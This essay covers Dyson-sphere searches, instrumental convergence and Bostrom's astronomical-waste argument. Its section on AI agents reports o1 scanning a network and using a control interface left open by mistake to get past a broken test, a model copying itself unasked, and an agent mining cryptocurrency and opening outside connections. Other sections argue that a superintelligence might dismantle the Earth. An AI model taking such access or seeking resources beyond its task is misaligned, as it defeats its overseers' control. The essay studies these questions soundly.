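The universe also gets colder as it expands. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, that advanced civilisations may be saving their resources and sleeping until the colder universe lets them compute with less energy. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

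The claimed gain follows from the Landauer limit, which falls with temperature. The microwave background is now at 2.7 K. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, it will fall towards a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by the faint radiation associated with the cosmic horizon. At that temperature a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The wait would be a little over a trillion years, about 90 times the present age of the universe.

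A sleeping civilisation able to turn matter completely into energy would lose very little by letting the stars burn in the meantime. The Sun, for example, will radiate away less than a thousandth of its mass in ten billion years. Such a civilisation would, however, have reason to stop matter from escaping or falling into black holes. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković recognised that looking for signs of such efforts would test their hypothesis. So far, galaxies appear to lose gas and form black holes without interference.

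In 2019 the physicist Charles Bennett, who helped found the theory of reversible computing, published a comment with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel arguing that waiting brings no such gain. They pointed out that erasing a bit means moving its disorder somewhere else. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy this takes when the disorder goes into surroundings at temperature T. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had assumed that the disorder must end up in the microwave background.

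A computer can also clear its errors without using the cosmic background, by swapping the contents of an error-filled memory with those of a blank one. The exchange is one bit for one bit at any temperature. Any physical system that is more orderly than it has to be can serve the same purpose as the blank memory, and the present universe contains enormous amounts of such matter. Until that matter ran out, a civilisation would lose nothing by computing now instead of waiting. After that, it might have to rely on the background. The original paper had no detailed model of the claimed gain, so Bennett, Hanson and Riedel built one and used it to show where the argument failed.

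Their reply removes the main reason to sleep. Some civilisations could still be sleeping, but the hypothesis works only if practically every advanced civilisation has a strong enough motive to do so, and the 10³⁰-fold gain was the only motive that strong.

### Searches around nearby stars

While theorists looked for reasons why such computers might be hidden, astronomers searched for visible ones. A Dyson sphere's infrared radiation peaks at a wavelength of about 2,900 microns divided by its temperature in kelvin, or about 10 microns at 300 K and 29 at 100 K. Dust around newborn and dying stars can look similar because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. Astronomers can often identify dust by a spectral feature at a particular wavelength, such as the 11.3-micron emission of silicon carbide, whereas an ideal shell would have the smooth spectrum of a blackbody.

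Early searches covered few stars. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Jun Jugaku, Shiro Nishimura and their colleagues checked 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years and found that none was likely to have even a partial Dyson sphere.

IRAS allowed a search of almost the whole sky, recording about 250,000 sources and taking spectra of some of them. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, began with 11,224 spectra and kept the 6,521 sources of good quality that appeared to be between 100 and 600 K. He discarded unsuitable types of spectrum, which left 1,527, then examined those individually and kept 295. Most of the 295 turned out to have a spectral line or to be known dusty stars.

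Sixteen somewhat interesting sources remained, and three of them fitted a blackbody spectrum well. The best, IRAS 20369+5131, has a smooth spectrum at 376 K and no visible star. If it is as luminous as the Sun, it is about 140 light-years away. But it could also be a red giant more than 2,000 times as luminous, hidden in dust about 6,400 light-years away. One astronomical database lists it as a carbon star, a common type of dusty giant.

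Carrigan calculated that the spectrometer could have detected a sphere with the Sun's output up to 300 parsecs away, or nearly 1,000 light-years. About a million Sun-like stars lie within that distance, though he did not rule out a sphere around each one. He also rejected 43 of the last 65 sources because their spectra fitted a blackbody too poorly, but noted that some could still be Dyson spheres.

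### Project Hephaistos and its seven candidates

Carrigan's method works best for complete spheres. A partial sphere would leave its star visible but slightly dimmed, with extra infrared light. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, has been looking for stars like this. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) compared the colours and brightness of more than 100 million stars with those expected of stars with partial spheres. In the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a partial sphere. Dust and background objects produce the same colours, so the true share could be zero.

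In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) then searched about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs for individual candidates. They took distances and visible brightness from the Gaia satellite, near-infrared measurements from the 2MASS survey, and measurements at longer infrared wavelengths from the WISE satellite. About 320,000 of the stars had usable detections at both 12 and 22 microns. They compared each of these stars with 220,745 models, made by adding imaginary spheres to the measurements of 265 real stars. The spheres had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and blocked 10 to 90 per cent of the star's light.

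About 11,000 stars matched a model closely. A neural network removed those that seemed to lie in glowing dust clouds, and further tests removed young, variable and probable double stars. Removing stars with weak signals left 368. Suazo and colleagues inspected all their images by eye and found that in 328 cases the infrared came partly from a neighbouring object. Seven candidates, labelled A to G, passed every test.

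All seven candidates are M dwarfs (small, cool, red stars) between about 470 and 900 light-years away. Their infrared would fit spheres at 100 to 275 K that intercept 3 to 16 per cent of the starlight. Ordinary discs of debris are usually colder and intercept less than 1 per cent, and astronomers have found very few discs of any kind around M dwarfs. Suazo and colleagues therefore had no ready natural explanation, but they said it was premature to presume that the infrared came from Dyson spheres. They expected about two stars in their sample to lie by chance in front of a distant galaxy with the right infrared colours. Candidate G already looked suspicious, because its position at 12 microns was more than 5 arcseconds from its position at shorter wavelengths.

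Radio observations strengthened that suspicion. Later in 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion checked radio surveys and found sources close to candidates A, B and G. They proposed that these were distant galaxies full of warm dust, and that WISE had blended their infrared light with that of the stars in front. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of the source near G. Its compact parts emit radio waves far too intense for an M dwarf but typical of a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.

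This makes a background galaxy by far the best explanation for G and a likely one for A and B. The other four have no known radio source, but many dusty galaxies are too faint for the radio surveys to detect. Ren, Garrett and Siemion thought such galaxies might account for all seven. Sharper infrared images could show whether the heat comes from the star or from a point beside it.

In 2024 Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg trained a model to predict the infrared brightness of about 5 million stars more like the Sun than M dwarfs are, and found 53 that were brighter than predicted. Collisions between planets or asteroids can produce enough warm dust to explain this kind of excess.

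### Searches for whole galaxies

A civilisation that enclosed star after star would eventually change the appearance of its galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search*, published by Roger Griffith and colleagues in 2015, used data from the WISE space telescope to look for this in about 100,000 galaxies. None converted more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than half, but dust in regions of intense star formation can do this naturally. Garrett compared the infrared and radio emission of the most promising galaxies and found that most followed the pattern of ordinary star-forming galaxies.

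The survey would have missed a civilisation that enclosed only the dimmer stars. Lacki points out that about 97 per cent of the starlight near the Sun comes from stars more luminous than the Sun, and about 85 per cent from stars more than ten times as luminous. A civilisation could enclose every Sun-like star and red dwarf in its galaxy, the great majority of its stars, and change only about 3 per cent of the light.

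The bright stars also take the most material to enclose. Lacki calculates that a sphere of habitats weighing a tonne per square metre would need 60 Earth masses around the Sun. One around a red giant might need a thousand Jupiter masses, about as much as the star itself. This is mainly a problem for living space, since solar collectors can be far lighter.

Lacki considered a galaxy filled with his artificial dust instead of separate Dyson spheres. He calls such a galaxy a blackbox. Its screen would be as wide as the galaxy and less than about a degree warmer than the microwave background, so WISE could not detect its heat, but the Planck satellite, which mapped the background itself, could. Lacki searched Planck's catalogue of sources at a frequency of 100 gigahertz and found none with the right spectrum. This rules out blackboxes the size of the Milky Way within 700 million parsecs (2.3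 billion light-years), a region containing some 3 million galaxies. He estimates that a closer study of the same catalogue could cover 30 million.

### What could the searches have missed?

The table compares the four main searches.

| Search | What it examined | What it could recognise | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRAS spectra | 11,224 infrared sources | Complete spheres at 100–600 K with the Sun's output, within about 1,000 light-years | Hotter or colder spheres, and any that resemble dusty stars |
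| Gaia, 2MASS and WISE | 5 million stars within about 1,000 light-years | Partial spheres at 100–700 K | Complete spheres, whose stars Gaia can't see, and swarms with units large enough to make the star flicker |
| WISE galaxies | About 100,000 galaxies | Galaxies with most of their starlight turned into mid-infrared | Galaxies with only their fainter stars enclosed, or with very cold spheres |
| Planck | About 3 million galaxies | Galaxy-wide screens just above the background temperature | Galaxies with separate spheres around their stars |

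The temperature limits of the two searches around nearby stars exclude some of the likeliest designs. A compact shell at 1,000 K, which takes little material, is too hot for either search, and the shell at about 90 K that would use up Bradbury's whole budget of material is just too cold. A nested brain would look the same from outside as a single shell, because its outermost complete layer hides the rest.

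A shell quickly becomes harder for WISE to detect as its temperature drops below 100 K. At 22 microns, the longest wavelength WISE measured, a shell at 100 K is nearly as bright as one at 300 K with the same total power. A shell at 50 K is about 50 times fainter, and one at 30 K is about 40,000 times fainter. Brightness drops even more steeply at 12 microns, where Suazo and colleagues also required a detection.

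Cold shells still emit all of their star's power, though, and are bright at longer wavelengths. At 100 gigahertz, a complete 10 K shell around a star with the Sun's output, 1,000 light-years away, would have been more than ten times brighter than Planck's detection limit. The main obstacle is telling a shell from interstellar dust, which is typically at around 20 K and emits in the same part of the spectrum. A shell at 20 to 90 K could therefore already be catalogued as a dust cloud or a distant galaxy.

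Most of the galaxy's stars have also never been searched. The five million that have been are about one in 20,000 of the stars in the Milky Way, even if it has only 100 billion. Project Hephaistos's best upper limit is one partial sphere per 100,000 stars. If that limit applied across the galaxy, there could still be up to a million partial spheres.

Lacki nevertheless concludes from the searches of galaxies that we are alone in the observable universe, or doomed, and very plausibly both. He assumes that a civilisation able to survive long enough would spread and rebuild its galaxy, so he takes the absence of rebuilt galaxies to mean that such civilisations don't arise or don't last. But if some civilisations build a single brain and stop, as in Stross's novel, they could be numerous without affecting any galaxy survey. The searches are therefore strong evidence against civilisations that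 take every star they can reach, but much weaker evidence against those that stop at one.

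## Would a more capable mind want more matter?

Whether anyone builds a brain around one star, or around every star within reach, depends on what advanced minds want. According to an influential argument in AI research, their particular aims make little difference, because nearly every aim is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. Its supporters call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, including resources.

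### The argument for taking everything

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes it as caring only about winning games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob banks to get them. It would want resources early, to use them for longer and to stop others from using them first. Most resources are in space, so it would want to go there too.

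In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, he noted, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. Likewise, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would collect matter because it had worked out that matter was useful.

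Applied to the planets, the argument has five premises:

1. A superintelligence has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Matter and energy help with almost any goal.
3. Each further amount of matter is worth more to the agent than it costs to collect.
4. The agent's goal gives little or no weight to leaving the Earth and its people alone.
5. No other agent can stop it.

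If all five are true, the agent takes the planets apart, including the Earth.

The case for the second premise is that good enough technology can turn matter into nearly anything. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists extra hardware, backups and protection among the uses for matter. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares an AI that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds, one that only wants to keep a button pressed, and one that wants a civilisation of happy beings spread across the galaxies. All four would want to move matter and energy efficiently.

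For the third premise, Bostrom pointed out that matter becomes easier to acquire as technology improves. Once an agent can build a self-copying space probe, a single successful launch could eventually bring it the resources of many galaxies. He thought that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to harvest matter from elsewhere, because it could use that matter to defend the planet and calculate how best to use it.

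### Why a small share of sunlight would not protect the Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the claim, made by some supporters of rapid AI development, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

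Yudkowsky accepts that the Earth's share of sunlight is tiny. A planet of radius R at distance d from the Sun intercepts πR²/4πd² of the sunlight, which for the Earth is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this with the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

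A shell with a hole in it collects slightly less power than a complete one. An agent that wants power and has no interest in the Earth therefore has a small reason to close the hole and no reason to leave it open. Random generosity wouldn't help the Earth either. If Arnault gave $77 each to things picked at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things to spend money on.

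This refutes the inference that the Earth is safe because the solar system is large. It doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would care about people, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate and longer argument. He adds that an AI that did care would not need a large solar system to keep people alive. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

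In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue more broadly that developers cannot reliably choose a superintelligence's goals, that those goals would almost certainly leave out human welfare, and that people would die because the AI had other uses for the planet. They don't object to using the stars as such. In a footnote quoted in Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, they hope that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, will eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder".

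### What the Earth is worth to a star-sized computer

A Matrioshka brain could gain both sunlight and matter from the Earth, and the matter is more valuable. A complete shell's computing rate grows as the fourth root of its mass, so the value of the Earth's matter depends on how much the builder already has.

If an agent has already turned Mercury, Venus and Mars into a shell, it has used 0.98 Earth masses. Adding the Earth multiplies the total mass by 2.02 and the computing rate by the fourth root of 2.02, which is 1.19. If the agent has also used the four giant planets, it already has 446 Earth masses, and adding the Earth raises the rate by only 0.06 per cent. Memory is proportional to mass, so in every case adding the Earth increases memory by a larger percentage than the computing rate.

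| What the computer already uses | Gain in bits erased per second from adding the Earth | Gain in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus and Mars | 19% | 102% |
| The rest of Bradbury's budget of 10²⁶ kg | 1.6% | 6% |
| All the other planets | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| All the other planets and the Sun's heavy elements | 0.005% | 0.02% |

The last two rows are calculated as if the hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn were as useful as rock, which is generous. If these gases are less useful, the Earth is worth relatively more.

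Even a gain of 0.06 per cent is more than a million times what the sunlight that reaches the Earth would add. Over a year, closing the hole in the shell would add about a hundredth of a second of computing, while using the planet would add about five hours. A superintelligence might therefore be willing to leave a hole for sunlight and still want the planet behind it.

Taking the Earth apart also requires energy, about a week of the Sun's full output, which the agent could have used for computing. With ideal machinery, an agent that had only the other rocky planets would make up the lost computing in five weeks, while one that already had every other planet would need about 33 years. Wright expects most Dyson spheres to be fairly warm, and so fairly small, because collecting mass presumably takes some effort and the returns fall so steeply. But 33 years is a short wait for a machine that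 could run for billions of years. In that case, dismantling the Earth is like an investment that returns 3 per cent a year, so the decision may depend on how patient the agent is.

An agent that wants enough computing for a fixed task may never need the Earth, because four-fifths of Mercury would make a complete shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, at 1 kilogram per square metre. One that wants as much computing as possible would take the Earth if it was patient, but it would gain far more by going to another star. Around a second star like the Sun, a shell made from the Earth alone would add 22 per cent to the output of a brain made from all the other planets, nearly 400 times what the same matter would add around the Sun.

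An agent that needs memory has a stronger reason to keep collecting matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun has the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that Lloyd's ultimate limits on speed and memory rise with a computer's mass. An agent that followed this reasoning would take the Sun apart, and the Earth would lose its sunlight whether or not the agent wanted the planet.

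An agent that fears rivals cares more about who controls matter than about how much computing the matter could support. A single self-copying factory on the Earth could grow into a competitor, and Bostrom counted people as possible threats as well as raw material. Such an agent would have a reason to disarm the Earth or watch it closely. This would take far less energy than dismantling the planet, though dismantling it would end the need to guard it.

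### One ambitious agent or many competing ones

In *Accelerando*, no single mind decides to dismantle the planets. The Vile Offspring, the posthuman minds that take over the inner solar system, trade with one another in an economy too fast and complex for ordinary people to join. Minds in the novel's alien Matrioshka brain also treat matter as scarce. In a world like this, an agent that stops acquiring matter risks falling behind those that continue.

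Competition can make the Earth worth taking even when the brain as a whole gains almost nothing. If a thousand owners shared all the other planets equally, each would have less than half an Earth mass, and whoever took the Earth would have more than three times as much matter as any other owner. The brain's total computing would rise by only 0.06 per cent, but no owner could safely let another have the planet.

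This mechanism requires several agents of similar strength, a real advantage from having more matter, and no authority that can enforce a limit. The agents' goals can be as modest as survival. An enforceable agreement would stop the consumption, as would a single winner with modest goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument applies even to a single agent with no rivals, provided that more matter would always advance its goal. No one could hold such an agent to a treaty. It would stop only if its goal had a limit, if it cared about what it was destroying, or if dismantling the next planet would use more resources than it gained. Competition could even restrain it. Bostrom noted that an agent that started late might find everything within reach already claimed, and he admitted he did not fully understand how superintelligences would behave if each suspected that others existed.

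Yudkowsky combines both causes. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or another company would continue. Market competition would keep producing more ambitious systems until one wanted all the sunlight. He thinks an international treaty against building superintelligence could prevent this. Any modest systems built earlier would have an interest in stopping the ambitious one, and his reasoning assumes that it could overpower them.

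### Do most goals favour taking resources?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek resources. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. He represents her desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world could be, higher for the ones she likes better, then picks a function at random and asks which action would be rational for her.

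Gallow finds no general tendency for Sia to seek survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. He does find three weaker tendencies. She will tend to make choices that leave less to chance, that protect her existing desires, and that give her more choices later. More matter might give her more choices in some situations, but Gallow stresses that having more choices is not the same as having more resources.

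He also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

Gallow's result depends heavily on what "random" means. If every possible world gets its own random score, a world where the Earth has been dismantled for computing is as likely to score above a world with the Earth intact as below it, however much computing power it gains. In practice, developers train AI systems for tasks such as proving theorems, writing software or making money, and more resources usually help with these. Gallow accepts that training an AI for a task might make it want to do that task, and he assumes random desires only for the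 sake of argument. But if that assumption is unrealistic, supporters of the thesis need evidence about what training produces, and can't rely on the variety of possible minds.

He also questions the common assumption that resources would cost a superintelligence little. A cost is something an agent wants to avoid, so the assumption depends on what the superintelligence wants. The estimate of 33 years for the Earth avoids this problem only if the agent measures everything in computing.

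Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in many simplified environments, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to keep options open. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost has only one possible future, while a player who escapes has many, so a reward placed at random will probably lie in a future that the player can reach only by escaping.

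The Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such theorems do not establish the catastrophic conclusions people draw from them. An agent might want some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. Turner himself has warned that proofs about ideal behaviour are a poor guide to what trained systems will do. The amount an agent wants matters even more for the dismantling of the planets, because an agent could value resources and still stop after dismantling Mercury.

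### What AI agents have done so far

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a group at Utrecht University, objects that a goal has no meaning outside the set of options a program searches. A chess program searches through chess moves, and robbing a bank isn't one of them. This fairly describes Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which contests every pawn but considers only chess moves. Yudkowsky uses Stockfish to show that a machine can be tenacious without having emotions.

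AI agents based on language models can search much more widely because they can write and run programs. Yudkowsky's main example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a control interface the testers had mistakenly left open. It tried to repair the program, failed, and then used the interface to start a new copy with a command that printed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. Yudkowsky argues that this training also taught it to notice errors, back up and try another route, and that AI companies will keep rewarding such persistence because hard problems require it.

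Later reports describe behavior closer to resource-seeking. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues found that a language model told to make money sometimes pursued the goal of copying itself, unasked. At the end of 2025, an Alibaba team reported that during training an agent called ROME had used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer, though its tasks required neither.

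These reports show that AI agents sometimes use resources or access that nobody offered them, but the amounts were small and the agents gave up almost nothing to take them. The argument about planets depends on whether an agent would keep collecting after it had enough for its task, even if it had to give up something significant to do so, which none of these cases tested.

### Could people pay for their sunlight?

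People might try to trade with a superintelligence in return for sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, and Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

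The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and people whatever happens. Yudkowsky points out that horses had no such guarantee when cars arrived, and many went to the glue factory because their work no longer paid for their hay. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something that the superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same light. That seems unlikely, since most of the Earth's sunlight only warms the ground and sea.

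People might offer something only they could supply, such as knowledge of human life, but a superintelligence could record this once and keep the recording, much as Bradbury proposed to do with the surfaces of the planets.

A reader of the essay suggested that a superintelligence might spare humanity for the sake of its reputation, because other superintelligences it met might trust it more if it had not destroyed its makers. Another reader replied that humans would be like rocks to such minds, so the others would learn little from how one of them had treated creatures unable to bargain. The idea also works only if other superintelligences exist within reach, and searches of the sky have found no sign of any.

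### Would a limited goal be enough?

Bostrom argued that even an AI with a limited goal could have a reason to take a planet. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use more matter to keep checking its count, because no number of checks would make it completely certain. Bostrom's argument assumes that the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing it cares about by continuing. A designer could remove the problem by making the agent satisfied with 99.9 per cent certainty, or by giving it even a slight dislike of using resources.

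Yudkowsky doubts that an agent would stay satisfied with "good enough." An agent that wants only an acceptable result could get one by building a second agent that tries for the best possible result, and it might well do so if that were the least work. This is a real danger, but the first agent has no particular reason to prefer this to a simpler method that also works. Its choice would depend on details of its design that the argument leaves open.

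His other reason is that training may not produce a single goal. He imagines an AI with a hundred different desires, at least one of which probably has no limit. Because of that one desire, the AI would gain from every additional unit of energy and so would want to enclose the Sun. But the hundred might also include a faint wish to leave existing creatures alone, which could matter a great deal.

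### How much would a superintelligence have to care?

Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is open to this reply because Arnault does give money away. One reader put his donations at around $100 million, or about 0.06 per cent of his $170 billion. By coincidence, a brain made from all the other planets would give up the same share of its computing by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky answers that he meant only that a powerful mind won't use even a little of its resources on a goal it doesn't have.

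Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, discussed this possibility with Soares in 2023 in the comments on Soares's posts *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?* and *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free*. Christiano thought that a superintelligence might care slightly about what existing people want, as humans care slightly about weaker creatures, and that even a trillionth of its resources could make a large difference to those people. Soares considered such concern too specific to expect by default, because an AI could care about something that resembles human welfare and satisfy it with fewer resources and without any actual humans. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay added that an AI might keep people in conditions they would hate, possibly worse than death.

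A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times what humanity uses now. That could power artificial habitats or a very large number of uploads, but it is only about a 450th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A superintelligence confined to the solar system could therefore care enough to keep people alive somewhere and still take their planet.

If the agent spread to other stars and built similar brains around 100 billion of them, sparing the Earth and all its matter would reduce its total computing by less than one part in 100 trillion. Yudkowsky is right that wealth makes no difference to an agent that doesn't care at all about sparing the Earth. But if an agent cares slightly, the wealthier it is, the less it has to care to leave the Earth alone. The Earth would still have to survive the early years, when the agent had only the other rocky planets and taking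 the Earth would make it 19 per cent faster.

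## Is it a loss to leave the stars unused?

A superintelligence might want the stars for whatever goal it had. Some philosophers think people have a moral reason to want them too, because the energy that stars now radiate into empty space could support an enormous number of good lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the best-known version of this argument, estimates how many lives the stars in our part of the universe could support and how many are lost with each moment of delay in settling them.

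Other writers often use Bostrom's phrase differently. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, they usually mean what would be lost if expansion never happened, for instance because an asteroid wiped out humanity. Bostrom's paper finds that this loss would be far larger than the loss from delay.

### From a computing rate to a number of lives

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. Simulating convincing surroundings would not, he thinks, take much more. The number of lives follows in four steps:

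1. Dividing 10⁴² by 10¹⁷ gives 10²⁵ simulated people at a time around each star.
2. Multiplying by 10¹³ stars gives 10³⁸ people at a time.
3. If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.
4. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person, he also gives a biological estimate. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion lives. He says the exact numbers matter less than their huge size.

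### How much depends on Bradbury

One of the three numbers in Bostrom's main estimate, 10⁴² operations per second, comes from an unreviewed manuscript by Bradbury, which Bostrom cites in a footnote. Bostrom describes the computer that would run at this speed as planet-sized, but Bradbury's argument about heat implies that only its mass could be comparable to a planet's.

The figure of 10⁴² operations per second is still reasonable. If the Sun's whole output powered them, each operation could use 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 130,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. The table compares this with 2025 chips and with an ideal shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, keeping Bostrom's figure for the brain.

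| Computer | Operations per second | Simulated people per star | Power per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips of 2025 | 9 × 10³⁸ | 9 × 10²¹ | 44 kilowatts |
| Bostrom's figure, from Bradbury | 10⁴² | 10²⁵ | 38 watts |
| Shell at the Landauer limit, erasing one bit per operation | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.3 milliwatts |

Bostrom's figure allows each simulated person about twice the power a human brain uses. Even with 2025 chips, a star could support nearly a trillion times as many simulated people as his ten billion biological ones. Other errors are smaller. For example, he assumes every star is as bright as the Sun, whereas *A Map of the Universe* puts the average at roughly a twentieth of the Sun's brightness in blue light.

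The physics could thus raise or lower his estimate by several powers of ten, and it would still be enormous. Whether a simulated brain would be a person with experiences matters much more, because if it wouldn't, only the biological estimate remains.

### Why safety matters more than speed

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being. Bostrom argues that they should care more about preventing a catastrophe that ends humanity, or permanently ruins its prospects, than about advancing technology quickly. Settling the supercluster one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives, but a delay wastes only a small part of a very long future, whereas such a catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it.

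If the stars could support people for a billion years, a delay of ten million years in using them would lose 1 per cent of the total, as much as an extra percentage point of risk that everything is lost. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says that cutting the risk by one point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that a utilitarian's rule should be "Minimize existential risk!" The number of people per star cancels out of the comparison, so this conclusion doesn't depend on Bradbury.

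Distant galaxies are also moving out of reach as the universe expands, but too slowly to be much reason to hurry. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion per year. At that rate, cutting risk by one percentage point would make up for about 50 million years of delay.

Bostrom argues that the conclusion doesn't require strict utilitarianism. A person could also value friendship, character or beauty, as long as they don't value a good life less because many others exist or because it comes later. He adds that a moderate departure from either condition would not change the result. But discounting the future by 1 per cent a year would change it. If settlement began 10,000 years from now, 10³⁸ lives lived then would count for less than one life today. Economists often discount future benefits, but many philosophers see no reason why a person's date of birth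 should affect how much their life matters.

### How much could be reached, and at what cost?

The Virgo Supercluster is a tiny part of what a civilisation could reach. According to *A Map of the Universe*, a signal sent today could eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, 200 million times as many as Bostrom counted. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region we could still influence. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and around 95 per cent of the galaxies we can see lie beyond it.

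Armstrong and Sandberg intended their Mercury swarm to power the launch of probes to every galaxy within range. They count fewer galaxies because their probes travel slower than light and they include only bright galaxies. Electromagnetic launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, and most probes carry a rocket for braking. Each also carries a 30-gram machine that would copy itself on arrival. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes for each galaxy at that speed and two at lower speeds.

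| Method of braking | Speed, compared with light | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time needed to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket, only the expansion of space | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

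The times are based on the assumption that the swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of what they receive. Without those losses, even the fusion probes would need only about an hour of sunlight. The 30-gram figure is the most doubtful number, since it rests on their comparison with acorns. If the machine instead weighed 500 tonnes, like Freitas's design, powering the fusion launches would take 11,400 years. At Ord's rate, that delay would lose about two millionths of the reachable universe.

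A civilisation that reaches another galaxy may later lose contact with it. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), the paper that proposed the aestivation hypothesis, the expansion of space will eventually isolate groups of galaxies that aren't bound to each other by gravity. Even our own group will separate from the rest of the Virgo Supercluster. A civilisation that cared only about people it could talk to would gain little by expanding beyond its own cluster.

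### Do possible people have a claim to exist?

The loss Bostrom describes has no obvious victim, because the people who might have lived around other stars don't exist. Person-affecting views hold that we have obligations only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On such a view, failing to create happy people wrongs nobody, even if there could have been 10³⁸ of them.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that this leaves something out. Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, although it kills only about 1 per cent more people. The most natural explanation is that it also prevents all future generations from existing. But someone who rejects that explanation can point to other losses, such as the end of every culture and every project that people hoped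 others would continue.

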